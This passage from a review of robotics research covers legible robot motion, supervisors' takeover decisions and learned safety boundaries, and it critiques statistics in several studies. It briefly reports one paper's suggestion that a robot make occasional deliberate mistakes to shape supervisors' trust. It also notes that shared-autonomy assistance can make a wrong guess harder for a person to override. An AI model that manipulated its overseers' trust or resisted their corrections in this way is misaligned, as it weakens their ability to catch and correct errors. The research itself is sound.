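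Halfway through each attempt, the computer paused and the participant said which goal they thought it had inferred. The 20 participants answered correctly in 54% of trials when the computer took the direct route, 96% with moderately legible help and 99% with highly legible help. The test favored legible motion because the goals were almost in line with each other as seen from the start, so the direct route revealed very little about which one the computer had inferred. Highly legible help did not improve on moderately legible help in ratings of how well participant and computer had worked together, and some participants found it too assertive.

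Another 15 people did a similar task with a real robot arm and two boxes 8 cm apart. With legible help, the task took 11.1 seconds on average instead of 9.9, though people used the controller less. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident about the wrong goal. Their results show that legible motion can confirm that a robot has understood, but not whether it can reveal a mistake, which a supervisor also needs.

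### When the observer expects something else

Dragan and Srinivasa's first experiment did not work as planned for HERB, because people found its straight reach no more predictable than its curved one. To find out why, the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the bottle, and got five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would have to come in from the right to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected the same direction, thinking a robot would be more careful than a person. The others expected HERB to move one joint at a time, to grasp the bottle from above, or to push against the other object.

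The planner had used the wrong cost function, and no single function would have suited all five people. A robot could try to learn a cost function for each supervisor from demonstrations, or supervisors could get used to how the robot moves. Dragan and Srinivasa report that familiarity helps, but much less when the movement is unnatural. At the kitchen counter, the two people who expected HERB to keep clear of the other object would probably not have mistaken a swing to the right for a malfunction.

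The cost function can also penalize paths near obstacles. But in Dragan and Srinivasa's example, the planner still moved the path much closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, because that was the way to distinguish the two goals. Such a planner could therefore steer the hand toward the candle in the kitchen example.

### More objects and other viewpoints

Exaggeration works best with two possible goals. If a second jar stood to the right of the cup, swinging away from one jar would mean swinging toward the other. Dragan and Srinivasa found that the most legible path to the middle of three goals is the straight one.

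A crowded table is harder still. In *Through the Clutter* (Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues, 2024), 40 people watched real robots reach for an object among either 5 evenly spaced objects or 20 jumbled ones. The robots stopped partway, and the participants guessed the target. Their guesses were significantly farther from the target on the cluttered table with both of the legible planners tested. The planner that pushes the hand away from every object except the target did better than the other in clutter, but no better on the tidy table. The cluttered table had both more objects and less space between them, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. It does show that a planner's success with a few well-spaced objects is a poor predictor of how well it will work in a real kitchen.

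The standard formula also does not account for where the observer stands. If the supervisor stood at the right-hand end of the counter, she would see the swing mainly as the hand coming toward her. In *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) showed 102 people the first half of two simulated reaches from one of three angles, and the share who guessed the goal correctly changed with the angle.

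Sometimes an observer can see only part of the path. Yammanuru and colleagues calculated how legible different paths would be to someone who could see only one region between the start and the goals. The most legible path for someone who could see everything curved around that region and scored only 0.333, while a straight line through it scored 0.440. Even a path planned for the observer with the limited view reached just 0.452, because staying in view meant moving toward the wrong goals. For several friendly observers, the planner adds up the scores each would give to the part they can see, so the chosen path may not be the best for any of them. All of these scores come from the observer model, without any human participants.

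### The wrong kind of intention

An observer model can represent people's reasoning well but still be wrong about what they are trying to work out. Goyal and colleagues had 45 people walk back and forth along a two-meter-wide hallway while a robot came toward them. In one version of the robot's program, the possible goals were the two ends of the hallway. The most legible path was then the most direct one, since nobody could confuse one end with the other. In other versions, the possible goals were passing on the left and passing on the right.

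The version that conveyed the robot's destination got the lowest average rating for competence, 4.62 on a nine-point scale. Two versions that conveyed which side the robot would pass on, and adapted that side to the person, scored 5.66 and 5.75. People also walked less smoothly when the robot conveyed its destination, and several said it had taken the path they were on. Yet the versions did not differ significantly in participants' ratings of how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was going. People could tell its destination in every version, but they also needed to know how it would get past them.

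A supervisor who wonders whether the arm's elbow will clear the jar has a similar problem.

### Disagreement between legibility formulas

Researchers have proposed many other ways to score legibility. Some use how close the hand is to the target or which way it is moving. Wallkotter and colleagues compared ten formulas from six papers. They filmed a real robot arm making eight hand-designed reaches for one of three objects and showed the videos to 640 people, stopping each one after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the movement. Then they checked whether each formula ranked the clips in the same order as the share of people who guessed the object correctly.

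Most formulas had a correlation of around 0.5 with people's guesses, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This may overstate how good the formulas are, because people guessed better as they saw more of a reach, and any score that rises along the path would partly match that improvement. Several formulas that also penalize long paths had negative correlations because people's guesses improved as the path got longer. The most accurate method uses people's guesses to compute its score, which defeats the purpose of having a model.

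Dragan and colleagues' score did about as well as most of the others but often ranked the clips differently. In the experiment with three viewing angles, it was higher for a straight reach than for one that people found clearer. That experiment included only two reaches, so it is weak evidence against the formula. Still, two planners that are both described as producing legible motion can differ in which of two paths they rate as more legible.

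### Legible motion from learned policies

Many newer robots learn to move from demonstrations instead of calculating each path from a cost function. Some use a diffusion model, a neural network that starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a movement like those it was trained on. An ordinary diffusion model reproduces the mix of direct and roundabout paths in its training data, so researchers have to steer it toward legible paths.

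Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, made legibility adjustable. They generated many different curves to each target and scored every point on a curve by how probable it made the true goal compared with the alternatives. The observer model behind these scores is simpler than Dragan and colleagues' because it considers only how near the robot's hand is to each goal. They then ranked the curves and labeled them from −1 for the most ambiguous to 1 for the most legible. A network trained on these labeled curves can draw a path for any level of legibility a user chooses, and a second network turns the path into robot actions.

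Shi and colleagues tested the system on simulated reaches for one of two blocks. At the highest legibility setting, it always reached the right block. For one of the targets in the two-dimensional version, it scored 1.96 on a measure of early distance from the wrong block, compared with 1.54 for an ordinary diffusion policy and 1.97 for Legibility Diffuser, an earlier method that always aims for maximum legibility. Lowering the setting made the paths steadily more ambiguous. The tests didn't include human observers. The labels are also relative to the training curves, so a setting of 1 means the most legible path in that collection, which an observer might still misread.

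A robot does not need to exaggerate its motion when its goal is already obvious. Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, therefore built a policy that switches between a legible style and an efficient one. They trained an ordinary diffusion policy on 200 demonstrations, froze it, and then trained two small add-on networks, one on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other on the most efficient fifth. Before the robot moves, the system defines an ellipse that stretches from the robot's hand to the area around the target. If another possible goal lies inside the ellipse, the robot uses the legible style. Otherwise it uses the efficient one.

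The table shows averages over 100 simulated runs of the block-reaching task. Detachment measures how far the hand stays from the wrong block, giving the most weight to early distance. Efficiency is higher for shorter paths. Both are scaled so that the training data range from 0 to 1.

| Method | Detachment, ambiguous scene | Efficiency, ambiguous scene | Efficiency, clear scene |
|---|---|---|---|
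| Ordinary diffusion policy | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Switching between styles | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.80 |

The switching policy was less expressive than Legibility Diffuser in ambiguous scenes, but its paths were much shorter, and it was the most efficient of the three methods when the goal was clear. All three reached the target in more than 98% of runs. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues also ran the policy on a real arm, where it took about five seconds to compute a movement. They did not test it with human observers either, and left user studies for future work.

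Without such studies, the scores are hard to interpret. Dragan and colleagues' formula at least estimates what an observer believes about the robot's actual goal, whereas detachment only measures distance from one wrong goal. An arm that swung away from the jar toward a sugar bowl could get a high detachment score while convincing the supervisor that it was reaching for the sugar.

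## Whether readable motion changes when people step in

An observer who guesses the robot's goal sooner may still take control of the arm. Most experiments on legible motion measure only people's guesses about the goal or their ratings of the robot afterwards. Very few vary legibility and also count takeovers. The clearest example is an experiment by Wang and colleagues at Yale University, in which people supervised a robot arm as it put colored shapes into holes.

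### The Yale experiment

Sixty people each watched the arm make 64 attempts to put a shape into the hole of the same color. They could push the arm aside at any point, and it gave way easily. The researchers told them that the robot was learning from their pushes and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. In fact the robot followed a script, and everyone received the full bonus.

The scripts differed in the robot's competence and style of movement. Left alone, the competent robot would have succeeded in 75% of its attempts and the incompetent one in 25%. Both came in predictable, legible and illegible versions. In the illegible version, the robot started toward holes it was not going to use. A different group of ten people saw each of the six combinations.

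Wang and colleagues expected legible motion to help people recognize mistakes sooner and therefore take over earlier. They also expected it to help people judge which attempts needed a takeover. The results supported neither hypothesis. Missed and precautionary takeovers did not differ significantly between the three motion styles. People took over from the incompetent robot an average of 14.8 seconds into the movement with legible motion and 14.3 seconds with predictable motion. For the competent robot, the averages were 13.6 and 13.5 seconds.

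This is weak evidence that legibility makes no difference, because the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. Averaged over both robots, people missed about 7% of failures and interrupted about 6% of attempts that would have succeeded, but these rates varied greatly from person to person. Judging by the spread the paper reports, two styles would have had to differ by about 7 percentage points in missed takeovers, or 11 in precautionary ones, to give an 80% chance of a significant result with 20 people per style. Even if legible motion had eliminated precautionary takeovers, the experiment would probably not have shown it. A similar experiment would need nearly 190 people per style to detect a halving of the competent robot's precautionary takeovers.

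There is no sign of a benefit in the raw counts either. Each group of ten saw 640 attempts, and the competent robot would have failed in 160 of them. People took over 211 times when it moved legibly, 175 times when it moved predictably and 153 times when it moved illegibly. At least 51 of the takeovers in the legible group must have been precautionary. One or two people who took over on almost every attempt could account for that, so it does not show that legible motion provokes takeovers. If people step in because they cannot read a robot, the illegible robot, which set off toward the wrong hole, should have drawn the most takeovers, but it drew the fewest among the competent robots.

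Part of the explanation may be that legible motion had little to reveal in this task. In half of the scripted failures, the robot went for a hole of the wrong color, which early motion can expose. In the other half, it put the shape down near the right hole instead of in it. If someone watching the competent robot becomes certain that it is heading for the right color, the risk of failure falls only from 25% to about 14%, because the near misses remain. For the incompetent robot, it falls from 75% to 60%.

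People also had little reason to act early, since a shape in the gripper does no harm until the robot puts it down. When they took over from the incompetent robot, less than 5% of the path remained on average, whether the motion was legible or predictable. A legible curve is most informative in its first half, so it is little help to someone who decides at the end. Legibility might matter more to the woman at the kitchen counter, who cannot wait that long because the jar may be on the floor by then. It is also uncertain how well the legible style worked, because the study did not measure which hole people thought the arm was heading for.

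Competence did affect timing. With legible motion, people took over earlier from the competent robot, when 16% of its path remained, compared with 4% for the incompetent one. With predictable motion, the figures were 14% and 5%. Wang and colleagues had expected the reverse because they thought people who trust a robot would wait longer. They report no such difference for illegible motion, so perhaps people hold a good robot to a higher standard but can step in early only if they can read its movement. This pattern is less certain than the statistics suggest, because they treat about 1,950 takeovers as independent although only 60 people made them. The tests on missed and precautionary takeovers avoid this problem by using one figure per person.

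Motion style also made some difference to the pushes. When the incompetent robot moved predictably, people who pushed harder tended to leave the shape slightly closer to where it belonged; the correlation was 0.18, compared with 0.01 for legible motion. The paper suggests predictable motion for an incompetent robot when designers want careful corrections, but a correlation that small is weak evidence for that advice.

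### An inconsistency in the competence figures

According to the paper, people missed 11.3% of the incompetent robot's failures but only 2.8% of the competent robot's. Of the attempts that would have succeeded, they interrupted 2.0% of the incompetent robot's and 9.8% of the competent robot's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people give a poor robot the benefit of the doubt and expect a lot from a good one. They also suggest that designers consider having a robot make occasional harmless mistakes on purpose, to reduce needless takeovers.

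These rates do not fit the paper's figure for the share of uncorrected attempts that were failures. Thirty people watched the incompetent robot make 1,920 attempts, of which 1,440 would have failed and 480 succeeded. If they missed 11.3% of the failures and interrupted 2.0% of the successes, they left 162 failures and 470 successes uncorrected. Failures would then make up 26% of uncorrected attempts, but the paper reports 4.1%. For the competent robot, the same calculation gives 1%, but the paper reports 7.1%.

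Averaging person by person instead of pooling the attempts cannot explain the gap. On average, people missed 11.3% of the 48 failures, or 5.4 each. Even if they had left all 64 attempts alone, those failures would be 8.5% of the attempts, about twice the reported share.

The labels for the two robots may have been swapped. Swapping them back on both the missed and the precautionary rates gives shares of about 9% for the incompetent robot and 4% for the competent one. These are close to the reported 7.1% and 4.1% if the labels on those figures are also swapped. But the precautionary rates probably have the right labels. If they were swapped, the competent robot would have drawn only 29 precautionary takeovers in total, and the legible group alone made at least 51. Swapping the labels on missed takeovers but not on precautionary ones fits the takeover counts best.

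| Labels exchanged | Uncorrected attempts that failed, incompetent robot | Uncorrected attempts that failed, competent robot | Takeovers, incompetent robot | Takeovers, competent robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 1% | 1,287 | 608 |
| Missed and precautionary | 9% | 4% | 1,447 | 455 |
| Missed only | 8% | 4% | 1,409 | 567 |
| Reported by Wang and colleagues | 4.1% (7.1% if exchanged) | 7.1% (4.1% if exchanged) | 1,411 | 539 |

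If that is what happened, people missed about 11% of the competent robot's failures and 3% of the incompetent robot's, the pattern the researchers originally predicted. The finding that people interrupt a competent robot more often when it would have succeeded would still hold, but the idea that they give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt would lose much of its support and rest mainly on the timing data.

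The inconsistent numbers do not prove that anyone mixed up the labels, because the researchers may have left out some attempts or calculated a rate differently from how they describe it. No erratum seems to have appeared. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) repeats the claim that people intervene earlier and sometimes unnecessarily when a robot seems competent, without revising the figures. The inconsistency does not affect the comparison between legible, predictable and illegible motion, because that comparison does not depend on which robot was which.

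Whether the labels are reversed affects what a robot should learn from being left alone. The 2025 paper advises developers to be especially wary of treating an uncorrected attempt as a good one when the robot is highly competent. If the labels are reversed, developers should be warier with the incompetent robot, because it has more failures for people to overlook.

### Which movements come before a takeover

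The 2026 study uses a larger dataset from the same task, with 120 people and 3,585 takeovers. The researchers trained a neural network to predict when a person would take over, but did not compare takeover rates between the styles of motion. The network used seven features of the arm's movement, including the legibility score, the efficiency of the path and whether the hand was moving straight toward the correct hole. The researchers then removed one feature at a time to see whether the predictions got worse.

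The network predicted later takeovers less well without the measure of efficiency. Removing the measure of straight movement toward the hole also made predictions worse, mainly for takeovers about 80–90% of the way along the path. The paper does not name legibility among the features whose removal made a difference, but this does not rule it out as a cause, because the features overlap. A hand that moves straight toward the correct hole usually also makes that hole look like a more likely target, so the network could recover much of the information in the legibility measure from the other features.

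The legibility feature also measures how far the robot's movement looked right, rather than how readable its intention was. The researchers calculated it for the hole where the shape belonged, even when the robot was going somewhere else, so an arm that moved very clearly toward the wrong hole would score low. This measure is closer to what a supervisor wants to know, but it is not what a legible planner maximizes.

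If inefficient movement prompts takeovers, exaggerated curves could prompt them too, because they give up efficiency to make the goal clear. The progress rule described earlier raises the same concern. But the network shows only that inefficient movement tends to come before takeovers, and in this task the robot often moved inefficiently because it was heading for the wrong place. To isolate the curve's effect, an experiment would have to vary the curve while the robot went to the right hole every time.

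### Working alongside a robot

Legible motion has clearer benefits when a person has to coordinate with a robot. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), 18 people filled tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched a colored cup and the person gathered ingredients from bins of the same color, so the person could start sooner if they could tell early which cup the robot was reaching for.

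Every participant worked with predictable motion, legible motion and "functional" motion, the researchers' term for motion that reaches the goal without hitting anything but doesn't account for who is watching. The researchers generated several functional paths and chose the least legible. All three motions took the same time. The main comparison came from an order in which two cups stood close together.

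People took longest to identify the cup when the robot used functional motion. They needed 33% less time with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. But the time to finish the order did not differ significantly between the two. In the videos, some people picked the right cup early, then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. A supervisor might likewise keep her hand near the robot's arm after correctly guessing where it is going.

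The experiment also offers evidence on whether a supervisor might mistake an exaggerated curve for a malfunction. Participants tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable than the straight one. Some called it direct, and some remembered the straight reach as heading for the other cup at first. The researchers then asked 16 people online, who had no task that depended on guessing the goal, which motion better matched their expectations. About 70% chose the straight one. A curve may seem natural to people who need it to guess the goal but odd to others. A supervisor could be in either group, depending on how much she doubts the robot at that moment.

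These results do not measure takeovers. Participants only needed to know which cup the robot had chosen, since any cup was acceptable, whereas a supervisor needs to know whether the robot has chosen correctly and will carry out the movement safely. Participants felt no safer with legible than with predictable motion. Most people kept working while the arm moved, even with the functional motion, which one person said had "tricked" her. Their main complaint about it was that they could not coordinate with it. Nobody had the job of stopping the robot, so the study cannot show whether the same people would have stopped it as supervisors.

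Chang, Gutierrez and colleagues found a smaller advantage in a similar experiment, reported in *Effects of Integrated Intent Recognition and Communication on Human-Robot Collaboration*. A robot emptied a cup into one of two bins, and 18 students had to empty theirs into the same one. They rated the teamwork as more fluent and the robot as more capable when its motion was legible. But legible motion had only a marginal effect on how soon they began moving toward a bin (p < 0.09), and no significant effect on the time from then until they started to pour.

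People may also respond only when the motion conveys the information they need. In the hallway experiment by Goyal and colleagues, conveying the robot's destination instead of the side it would pass on made people walk more abruptly and raised their workload. These walkers could not take over either, but they changed how they moved, which is more direct evidence of an effect than a rating.

### Letting go of the controls

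Shared autonomy, in which a robot helps the person steering it, is closer to supervision. In the system Liu and colleagues tested, the robot takes more control as it becomes more confident and as it nears the goal it has inferred. If the person lets go, the robot finishes the movement alone. Letting go is roughly the reverse of a takeover, and a person who cannot tell whether the robot has understood her has a reason to keep steering.

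At the halfway pause in the simulated version, participants said the computer had understood them in 38% of trials with direct help and 96% of trials with moderately legible help. Their average push on the controller was also about 47% lower with the legible help. On the real arm, legible help reduced the average push by 27%, but the movements took 12% longer, so total steering fell by only about 18%.

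These results are the best evidence here that people act on what they infer from legible motion. They don't show how many takeovers were avoided, because the measure doesn't distinguish pushes that help the robot along from pushes against it. The users also started out in control and had to decide when to stop steering, whereas a supervisor starts with her hands off and has to decide when to step in. Legible motion might make the first decision easier while hardly changing the second, especially if the supervisor is worried about the robot's grip or a puddle in its way.

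It is good for people to steer less only if they still resist when the robot is wrong. Liu and colleagues did not test that case, but they warn that legible help could make a confident wrong guess easier to see but also harder to override. When their robot is fully confident and close to its inferred goal, the person's input can count for as little as a fifth of the combined command.

Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024) studied a choice closer to a takeover decision in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, although their robot showed its guess about the goal on a display instead of through its motion. Twenty-five people online watched the arm start to reach toward one of three objects and chose whether to steer it or let it continue. They were more likely to let it continue when the display showed the probability the robot assigned to each goal. Ten people who operated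 a real arm also gave it fewer commands with the display.

The researchers conclude that people intervened more when the robot had guessed wrong and released control more when it had guessed right. A supervisor would want this pattern because it means people make fewer precautionary takeovers without missing more of the necessary ones. But the reported statistical tests cover total input and do not separate right guesses from wrong ones. Total input could fall by the same amount if the robot simply made people more passive.

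## Keeping the robot inside the supervisor's idea of safety

McPherson and colleagues reduced precautionary takeovers in an experiment with robots that weren't designed to show where they were going. Each robot turned away from an obstacle at about the point where its supervisor would otherwise have stepped in. The method addresses supervisors' doubt about whether the robot has detected an obstacle, but not doubt about its goal.

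### Safe sets

If a robot is heading for an obstacle and is already too close to turn away, a collision is unavoidable. A safe set is the set of states from which the robot can still avoid a collision, even if disturbances such as wind push it the wrong way. A state here means the robot's position and heading, and its speed if that can vary.

To find the safe set, engineers calculate a value, V, for every state. V is the smallest distance there would be between the robot and an obstacle if the robot avoided it as well as possible under worst-case disturbances. If V is negative, the robot may be unable to avoid a collision, so the edge of the safe set is where V is zero.

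The simulated vehicles in the experiment moved at a constant speed of 3 and could turn at a rate of at most 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per unit of time, so their tightest circle had a radius of 3. For a vehicle driving straight at the center of a round obstacle, with no disturbances, geometry gives:

V = √(D² + R²) − R − r

D is the distance to the obstacle's center, R is the radius of the tightest turn, and r is the obstacle's radius. If r is 1, V reaches zero when D is 2.65. A vehicle that starts its tightest turn there will just graze the obstacle.

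One common controller lets the robot drive freely inside the safe set and forces it to turn only at the edge. This keeps its paths short but makes them alarming to watch. The supervisor's mental version of the safe set depends on how sharply she thinks the vehicle can turn and how much room she wants it to leave. If she thinks it can turn at only 0.75 radians per unit of time, she imagines a turning circle of radius 4. If she also wants a margin of 0.2, she will step in when D is 3.3. She therefore takes over even from a vehicle that has detected the obstacle and would have turned when D reached 2.65.

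### Learning the supervisor's edge

McPherson and colleagues estimated the margin at which a particular supervisor steps in by showing her vehicles driving toward an obstacle and recording where she took over. They had already calculated a library of value functions, each for a different maximum turning rate. For each function, the fitting program computes V at all of her takeover points. If a function matches her mental model, V should be about the same at every point, because she always steps in at the same margin. The average of these values is the estimate of her margin, μ, and their spread, σ, measures how inconsistent she is. The program keeps the function that makes her takeovers most probable, which is usually the one with the smallest spread.

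The program needs takeovers from several directions because a single takeover can have more than one explanation. Stepping in at 3.3 fits a supervisor who underestimates the turning rate and wants a margin of 0.2, but it equally fits one who knows the true rate and wants a margin of 0.48. If the vehicle were aimed 0.8 to one side of the center, the first supervisor would step in 2.0 before the vehicle drew level with the obstacle, and the second would step in 2.4 before.

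Once the edge of what the supervisor considers safe is known, the robots use it in place of the true edge. A robot that has detected an obstacle turns away as soon as V, calculated with the supervisor's function, falls to μ.

### What crossing the edge tells the supervisor

A robot that turns at the edge of what its supervisor considers safe whenever it detects an obstacle will cross that edge only if it has failed to detect one. If the supervisor waits for a robot to cross before she takes over, every takeover is therefore necessary. McPherson and colleagues prove this for what they call an idealized supervisor, who always steps in at the same edge, and for robots that know exactly where that edge is.

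The proof also requires that the supervisor does not overestimate how sharply the robot can turn. If she underestimates it, the robot can carry out any escape she imagines, so it can always stay inside her safe set. But if she overestimates it, it may be too late to turn by the time the robot reaches the edge of that set. The proof covers only collisions with obstacles, so it doesn't apply to takeovers that happen because the robot has picked the wrong goal or is going too slowly.

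Supervisors are inconsistent, so they will make precautionary takeovers even if the robot has learned their average edge perfectly. Suppose a vehicle approaches 100 obstacles and fails to detect 20 of them. On about half of the other 80 approaches, the supervisor will be more cautious than her average and will step in just before the vehicle turns. She then makes about 40 precautionary takeovers along with the 20 necessary ones. The vehicle can prevent most of the precautionary takeovers by turning earlier. If it turns when V is still μ + 2σ, it will turn too late for her on only about 2 of the 80 approaches, assuming that she makes one judgment per approach.

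### The experiment

McPherson and colleagues recruited 12 people. Each drove a simulated vehicle with the keyboard for a minute to learn how it turned, and then marked where they would step in as vehicles approached an obstacle. In the main task, they supervised a team of vehicles driving back and forth across a screen with ten obstacles. The vehicles failed to detect an obstacle on 20% of approaches, and the supervisor could click on an obstacle to remove it. A crash lost twice as many points as a removal, so a removal was worthwhile only if the supervisor thought the vehicle had probably missed the obstacle. Clearing the whole screen in advance was pointless because a new obstacle appeared for each one removed.

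Each participant supervised three kinds of team. One turned at the edge of the true safe set, called the standard set. Another turned at the edge learned from that participant. The third turned at the edge of a conservative set, calculated as if each obstacle were twice its real size. In the example above, with a learned margin of 0.2, vehicles driving straight at the obstacle would turn at distances of 2.65, 3.3 and 4.0 respectively.

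The researchers also predicted the results from the 440 points where people had already stepped in. If a point lies inside the set a team uses, a vehicle that has detected the obstacle will still drive through that point, and the supervisor will probably interrupt it.

| Safe set | Earlier takeover points inside the set | Predicted precautionary takeovers, relative to standard | Average precautionary takeovers per trial | Observed, relative to standard |
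|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 397 of 440 | 100% | 12.54 | 100% |
| Learned | 220 of 440 | 55.4% | 7.31 | 58.3% |
| Conservative | 115 of 440 | 29% | 4.68 | 37.3% |

Both the learned set (p = 0.03) and the conservative set (p < 0.01) significantly reduced precautionary takeovers compared with the standard set. The predictions were close to the results, but the prediction for the learned set depends little on the details of the model, because an average edge will have about half of the points on either side.

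People did not trust the learned team significantly more than the standard one (p = 0.21), even though it had fewer needless interruptions. They also did not prefer the learned team to the conservative one, as their answers were indistinguishable from neutral (p = 0.8).

McPherson and colleagues also counted crashes and completed trips but report no figures for either, so it is unclear whether people missed more of the real failures when the vehicles turned earlier. The totals are also per trial, not per obstacle approached. A team that takes wide detours may approach fewer obstacles in the same time, which would lower its total even if people were no better at judging it.

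### Caution or a better match?

The conservative team had the fewest precautionary takeovers, and setting it up required no information about its supervisors. Its difference from the learned team was not statistically significant, and the analysis included only 11 people, so the experiment does not show that caution works better. It also gives no reason to think that matching the robot to the person works better.

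The two teams also differed in how much room they left for the supervisor's inconsistency. The learned team turned at her average edge, with no allowance for the times when she was more nervous than usual. The conservative team turned before the point where about three-quarters of the recorded takeovers happened. Under the model's assumptions, the learned team could have done the same by turning at about μ + 0.64σ. A fair test would set both teams to the same expected number of precautionary takeovers and compare the lengths of their paths. The learned team's paths should be shorter, because a learned edge would add room only in the directions where the supervisor wants it.

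For 9 of the 11 people, the learned set allowed tighter curves around obstacles than the conservative set. McPherson and colleagues suspect that people cared less about short paths than about being able to tell whether a vehicle had seen an obstacle. They suggest making efficiency matter more in the task and comparing the learned set with a baseline that is clearly more cautious than people's own safety boundaries. Three of the learned sets resembled the conservative set and three others resembled the standard set, so for about half of the participants, two of the three teams behaved much alike.

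Caution can lengthen the robot's path and can also keep it from finishing the task. In the kitchen, if the robot treats the jar as twice its real size, the cup may be inside the zone that the arm has to avoid. The supervisor will then have no reason to take over, but she will not get her cup. Training on takeovers can also make a policy overcautious, but here the designers choose the caution openly and can measure how much it reduces the robot's performance.

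### Showing earlier that the robot has seen the obstacle

Even a perfectly matched edge gives the supervisor very little time. In the example, a vehicle that has failed to detect the obstacle first shows this at 3.3, when it doesn't turn, and after 2.65 it can no longer be steered clear. If the unit of time is a second, she has about 0.2 seconds to notice and react. Understandably, people step in before they have the evidence. *Towards Mutual Understanding between Mortals and Machines in Motion for Safety* (McPherson, 2022) attributes some of the remaining precautionary takeovers to this, because the robots showed that they were safe only "at the last possible moment."

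The dissertation proposes applying the idea of legible motion to obstacles. The observer now has to decide between a robot that is avoiding the obstacle and one that does not know about it. Let J₀ be the cost of a path to the robot that does not know, which consists of the effort of steering and the distance by which it misses its destination. The cost to the robot that does know is J₁ = J₀ − W, where W is larger the farther the path stays from the obstacle. To be informative, the robot should choose a path that makes sense only if it has seen the obstacle, so it minimizes:

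(1 + α)J₁ − J₀

A larger α gives more weight to the task itself and less to informing the observer. Substituting J₀ − W for J₁ and dividing by α turns this into:

J₀ − (1 + 1/α)W

In this example, showing that the robot has seen the obstacle is mathematically the same as putting more weight on staying away from it. If α is 1, the weight doubles. The conservative team may have done so well because a wide berth is also a clear signal. McPherson suggests a refinement that a fixed buffer lacks, letting α grow during the movement. The robot would then exaggerate its detour early, while the supervisor is still deciding, and drive more efficiently afterwards. The dissertation illustrates the approach with computed paths but does not test whether it prevents takeovers.

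### Supervisors who expect too much

McPherson and colleagues excluded anyone whose learned safe set extended beyond the true one, as it would if they believed the vehicles could turn more sharply than they really could. Even among the remaining people, about a tenth of the recorded takeovers (43 of 440) came too late by the robot's own standards, at points outside the standard set where the vehicle was no longer guaranteed to turn away in time.

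A robot that used such a person's learned edge would hit obstacles that it had detected. Designers can easily prevent this by limiting the library to turning rates no higher than the real one, or by having the robot turn at whichever edge it reaches first. But neither fix helps with an obstacle that the robot has not detected. The supervisor will then wait for a turn that she believes is still possible and fail to take over in time, which only a more accurate mental model would prevent.

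Explicable plans, which follow the supervisor's expectations, have the same problem. In *Safe Explicable Planning*, Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2023) describe a robot that can put a box down in either of two places, and a person who expects it to use the nearer one, beside a cup. The robot should do so if the cup is empty, but knocking over a full cup could cause an electric shock, and the person may not be able to see whether the cup is full. Their planner picks the behavior that scores best in the person's model of the task, provided that its expected score in the robot's own model is at least a fraction δ of the best achievable. The designer chooses δ, and at 0.9 the robot can give up at most a tenth of its best expected score to meet the person's expectations.

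The limit depends on the accuracy of the robot's model, so a jar the cameras missed does not count against any plan. It also restricts the average score rather than the worst outcome, so a plan that rarely causes an accident can pass if δ is low enough. Hanni, Zhang and Montaño (2025) return to the same risk, that a robot trying to meet a user's expectations may become unsafe when it and the user understand the task or its dynamics differently.

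### Other ways to measure a person's sense of safety

More recent studies have modeled people's sense of safety without waiting for them to take over. Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, had 61 people rate how safe they felt near a mobile robot in a simulated medical evacuation. Thirty stood by as it passed, and the other 31 played casualties whom it came to collect. The researchers calculated what fraction of the range between an uncomfortably close 0.46 meters and a comfortable 3.7 meters remained after allowing for the robot's stopping distance. They then raised that fraction to a power, ρ, fitted to each person, to get a safety score. When half of the range remains, the bystanders' average ρ of 0.97 gives a score of 0.51 and the casualties' average of 0.29 gives 0.82, so the casualties tolerated a close robot much better.

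The same person might therefore need a different safety boundary in a different role. It is less clear how that boundary changes with familiarity. The paper concludes that casualties felt less safe the second time, based on a drop in their fitted score from 0.88 to 0.83. Yet their own ratings rose from 3.58 to 4.11 out of 5. Each person had a single ρ, so the fitted score could change between trials only if the robot's distance or speed changed. The ratings are therefore better evidence of how people felt. Pandey and colleagues fitted ρ after the study, so none of the robots acted on it.

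A single margin may also be too crude, since a supervisor will want more room around a glass jar than a plastic one. Zhang and Tron (2026), in *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, address this in a system where a person steers the robot and feels a force on the controls when it gets too close to something. Afterwards, the person replays the drive and marks, at a few moments, how strong the force should have been. The system learns from these marks how much weight to give the remaining distance and the speed of approach, with separate weights for different groups of obstacles. In simulation and on hardware, the forces came closer to what users had asked for. The person is in control throughout, so the study doesn't measure takeovers, but replaying a drive would also be a way to learn how much room a supervisor wants without alarming her first.

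A learned safety boundary may be wrong for a different robot. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) studied programs that infer what an expert is avoiding from the expert's behavior. They proved that, under idealized conditions, such a program recovers both the obstacle and all the states from which the expert could no longer have avoided a failure. A careful driver stays out of both, so her driving cannot reveal where the obstacle ends and those other states begin. The learned boundary therefore depends on how her vehicle handles, and it would be wrong for a heavier one. McPherson and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they specify the obstacle separately, but the turning rate they learn is still a belief about one particular vehicle.

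A supervisor's idea of safety can also change. In the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues, novices stepped in earlier than experienced people, and their timing varied less. A novice's limit may therefore be the easiest to learn and the first to go out of date. The robot can also keep that limit from changing. If the vehicle always turns at 3.3, a supervisor who thinks it cannot turn any later never sees that it can. The vehicle could turn slightly later each week and check whether she steps in, though this would cause a few more precautionary takeovers.

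## Displays, signals and explanations that announce what the robot will do

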